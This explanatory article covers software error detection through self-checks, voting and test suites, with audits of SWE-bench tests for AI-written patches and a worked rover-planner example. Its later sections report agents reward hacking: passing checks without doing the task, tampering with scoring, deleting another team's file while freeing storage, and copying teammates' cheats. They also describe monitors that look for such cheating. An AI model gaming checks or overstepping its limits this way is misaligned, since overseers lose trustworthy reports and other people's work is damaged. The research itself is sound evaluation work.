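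In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall had 24 programmers write *self-checks*, which are acceptance tests placed inside a program so they can examine intermediate values as well as the final output. Each programmer worked alone, first writing checks from the specification only, then adding checks to an existing program for the task. The researchers ran the modified programs and compared the errors the checks detected with those that voting detected.

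For the rover, a check based on the specification might test whether the plan has it photograph A before C. A check based on the code might test whether the planner's list of remaining rocks gets one item shorter after each photograph. Only someone who has read the code would know that the list exists.

Some programmers were much better than others at writing effective checks. Some checks that could have caught an error missed it because they were in the wrong place. For example, a check of the list of rocks finds nothing if it runs just before the faulty step. Many other checks introduced new faults by reporting errors that didn't exist, where the original program would have carried on correctly.

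Checks based on the specification alone were generally less effective than a combination of checks based on the specification and checks based on the code. A separate specification protects against mistakes in the program's rules, but someone who has read the code has a better idea of where it might go wrong. The order also matters, because programmers who read the code before working from the specification might copy the code's mistakes into their checks.

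The self-checks revealed faults that voting among 28 versions (the students' 27 programs and the reference program) had missed on a million random inputs. Voting compares only final results, which can be right even when a program gets one of the conditions behind them wrong. A self-check on that condition detects the error. The versions could also compare intermediate values, but only if they all calculated the same ones. Leveson and colleagues point out that there would then be no reason to write several versions.

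Voting can still find faults that checks miss. The thesis *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance* compared voting and run-time checks with testing, code reading and automatic analysis of how a program uses its data. In *An Empirical Comparison of Software Fault Tolerance and Fault Elimination*, Shimeall and Leveson (1991) reported that each of the five methods could find faults that the others missed, so none made another unnecessary.

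### Tests that accept wrong code

Much of the recent evidence comes from tests of AI-written code. A coding agent receives a problem description and a copy of a project's code, and returns a *patch*, which is a set of changes to the code. Comparing patches as text would reject many good ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' own. Developers instead use a *test suite*, which runs the patched program on a set of cases and checks the results.

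Many of the audits examine SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks with tasks from real software projects. Each project's developers wrote the tests for their own fix, the *reference patch*. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that engineers selected in 2024 to exclude faulty ones, and the public part of the harder SWE-bench Pro has 731.

In one task, an agent has to change how the web framework Django passes a password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail if the password were stored as a number.

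In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) exposed gaps in the tests by having a language model write wrong patches that passed every test, then write new tests to reject them. They ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all written by the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 percent), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

Some of these rejections may be mistakes. Wu and colleagues inspected their new tests before the main evaluation and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests, but they may have missed others.

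Wu and colleagues also describe PatchDiff, an audit of 877 patches that had passed the tests for SWE-bench Verified. Running all the developers' tests, instead of only those the benchmark selects, showed that 68 patches (7.8 percent) were wrong. The auditors then used output comparison, with the reference patch as the second version, and found suspicious differences on new inputs in 260 cases. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 patches wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51, about two thirds of those examined.

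Not all test suites are this weak. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 patches that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and found that only 4 (1.9 percent) were wrong. It attributes the low rate to the fact that debugging starts from a nearly correct program, which leaves less room for new mistakes. Most of the wrong patches rewrote much of the program.

Software maintainers apply a stricter standard than tests do. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed patches for 95 tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected many of the AI patches that had passed the tests. But a maintainer can reject a patch because it is hard to read, so the rejections don't measure how often the tests accept wrong code.

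### Tests that reject correct code

Suppose a test suite for rover planners includes the three-rock mission and accepts only the plan ABC. This test is another output comparison, so it will reject a sound planner that returns ACB or BAC.

Tests of patches often make this mistake. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that the diagrams show variable types. The reference patch added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, although the task description never mentions it. A patch that solves the problem using a function with a different name fails before the tests check any diagrams.

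OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 benchmark tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests enforced details that the description didn't specify. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For instance, one description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.

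Of the 138 tasks, 82 (59.4 percent) had serious flaws. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because models are more likely to fail a task whose tests reject correct solutions. But even if the other 362 tasks had no serious flaws, those 82 would make up 16 percent of the benchmark.

Such tests can also favor a model that has memorized the reference patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that a later release of Django had such a parameter.

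OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then found similar problems in it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that 200 of the 731 tasks were judged broken in a review with AI agents, and that engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. The company withdrew its recommendation.

Few audits measure both kinds of error on the same tests. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, did so for 30 random tasks from each benchmark, using a language model to judge whether patches were correct. VentureBeat reported the results in *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors for tests written by coding agents, by running those tests on 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong patches for 619 tasks.

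| Tests | Wrong patches not rejected | Correct patches not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Written by GPT-5.6-sol | 11.4% | 49.8% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.9% | 23.5% |

The first two rows come from a company with an interest in the result, but the large difference suggests that careful test design can reduce both kinds of error. Of the 12 agents Lu and colleagues studied, GPT-5.6-sol wrote the tests that caught the most wrong patches, but those tests also rejected half the correct ones. Its test suites made no mistakes on only 9.2 percent of the tasks, which was still the best result.

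*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks, found that the most common problem was tests that were too lenient. This finding and Datacurve's seemingly contradictory one can both be right, because the audit counted tasks with weak tests and Datacurve counted wrong verdicts. A weak test gives a wrong verdict only when someone submits a wrong patch that the test fails to catch.

Lu and colleagues used the benchmarks' official tests to decide which patches were correct, so some of their labels may be wrong too. In one task, the web server Caddy stopped working when a setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test rejected a correct patch for not giving an error message when the list was empty, though neither the task description nor the official tests require one. The test also accepted a patch labelled as wrong, because it didn't check the order of the addresses as the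 official tests do. But the task description doesn't mention the order, so that patch may have been acceptable.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) reduces such mistakes by checking programs only through the parts that users or other programs rely on, such as commands and file formats, so developers can name internal functions freely. This doesn't solve the problem when the visible results may also differ, as the rover's plans do.

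### How a check loses its independence

A check may share the program's mistakes if both rely on the same faulty source, such as a planner's domain model or an incomplete task description. Wu and colleagues cite a review of 300 SWE-bench tasks in which 10 percent of the descriptions lacked necessary information.

Some tools generate tests by running an existing program and recording its outputs. These tests can show whether a patch has broken something that used to work. But if the recorded outputs include the bug, the tests will reject any patch that fixes it. One such tool reduced the damage to existing features in 16 of 19 cases. With incomplete repairs, however, it helped in two cases and made two worse.

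Tests can also lose their independence when a language model writes both the code and the tests, because it may misunderstand the task the same way twice. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which AI-generated tests checked AI-generated patches. Of the 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed these tests, 50 (22 percent) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33 percent) failed. The experiment doesn't show how many of these failures came from a shared misunderstanding, since tests written by someone else might also have missed the errors. Both models are several generations old.

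In the same experiment, the models used the results of the generated tests to revise their patches. The number of Claude's patches that passed rose from 229 to 251, but the number of wrong patches among them rose from 50 to 64, so wrong patches accounted for most of the apparent improvement. GPT-4o's results were similar, with 22 more patches passing and 13 more wrong ones among them. A test that finds a fault during development is still useful, but passing it afterwards is weaker evidence that the patch is correct, because the producer has adapted the patch to that test.

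Some agents go further and *reward hack*, satisfying the check without doing the task as intended. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes interfering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

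OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. A test suite that is adequate for GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore be nearly useless for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios create opportunities to cheat, so rates on other tasks may differ.

Cheating can also spread between agents that are supposed to work separately. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still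 cheated. Agents that read one another's work therefore make poor redundant versions, since one agent's cheat can become a shared error.

Developers can keep some tests hidden until the agent has finished, so it can't fit its answer to them. But a hidden test can still contain the same misunderstanding as the code. It also stops being independent if developers repeatedly adjust the agent to score better on it.

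### Measuring a check before using it

Engineers can measure a check's false acceptances by giving it answers with known faults and counting how many it accepts. The LAAS group injected faults into a planner in a similar way to test its recovery system. To measure false rejections, engineers can give the check correct answers that differ as much as possible and count how many it rejects. Yu and colleagues used both kinds of answer to improve their tests. They had a language model alter the reference patches, then had three models vote on whether each altered patch still behaved like the original.

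Suppose a team wants coding agents to write planners for the rover. Its test suite runs each planner on ten missions and accepts it only if it passes all ten. To measure how often the suite accepts faulty planners, the team puts one fault into each of 40 copies of a working planner. For example, one copy lacks the rule about A and C, and another does not return to base. The suite accepts 6 of the 40 copies, a false acceptance rate of 15 percent.

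The team also uses a separate plan validator to check planners' plans on many missions, and collects 50 correct planners with different heuristics and tie-breaks. The suite rejects 12 of them, a false rejection rate of 24 percent. All 12 fail on the same mission, where the suite's expected answer is ABC and they return ACB or BAC.

The team replaces that comparison with the plan validator. The suite now rejects only one correct planner, which is too slow. Four of the six faulty planners that the suite missed ignore the battery limit, but none of the ten missions has a drive long enough to exceed it. The team adds a mission with such a drive, and the suite then catches all four.

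If the agents write a correct planner 70 percent of the time, these rates would have the following effect on 1,000 new planners:

| | First suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 15% | 5% |
| False rejection rate | 24% | 2% |
| Correct planners accepted, out of 700 | 532 | 686 |
| Wrong planners accepted, out of 300 | 45 | 15 |
| Share of accepted planners that are wrong | 7.8% | 2.1% |
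| Share of rejected planners that are correct | 39.7% | 4.7% |

Two of every five planners that the first suite rejected were correct. A team that examined only the accepted planners would have missed these wrong rejections.

The revised suite's error rates are probably too low, because the team measured them with the same planners it had used to find the weaknesses. The team should make new planners and measure again. If the suite accepted 2 of 40 new faulty planners, its actual false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent, so a critical system would need a much larger trial.

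The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on who produces them. If an answer is correct with probability *c*, and the check has a false acceptance rate *a* and a false rejection rate *b*, then

P(wrong | accepted) = (1 − *c*)*a* / [(1 − *c*)*a* + *c*(1 − *b*)].

If the agents were right only 30 percent of the time, 10.6 percent of the planners accepted by the same revised suite would be wrong, instead of 2.1 percent. The 19.8 percent that Yu and colleagues found is also a share of accepted outputs that were wrong, so it depends on both the tests and the agents and can't be compared directly with a false acceptance rate.

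These measurements are useful only if the trial answers resemble those the check will be used on later. Wu and colleagues describe a method that detects wrong patches by how much they change a program's execution. It accepted all 29 correct patches in a sample generated by repair programs, but rejected 16 of 194 patches by human developers, who had sometimes restructured the code. Injected faults have a similar limitation. The team can remove the known rule about A and C, but it can't deliberately leave out a rule that nobody has thought of. Real failures from earlier missions are valuable because they may include mistakes the team would not have invented.

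Researchers also test the monitors that look for cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated how much cheating its monitor misses by running it on examples that people had identified. It treats its published cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This avoids relying on a judge's opinion, but an agent may also find a shortcut that nobody planted.
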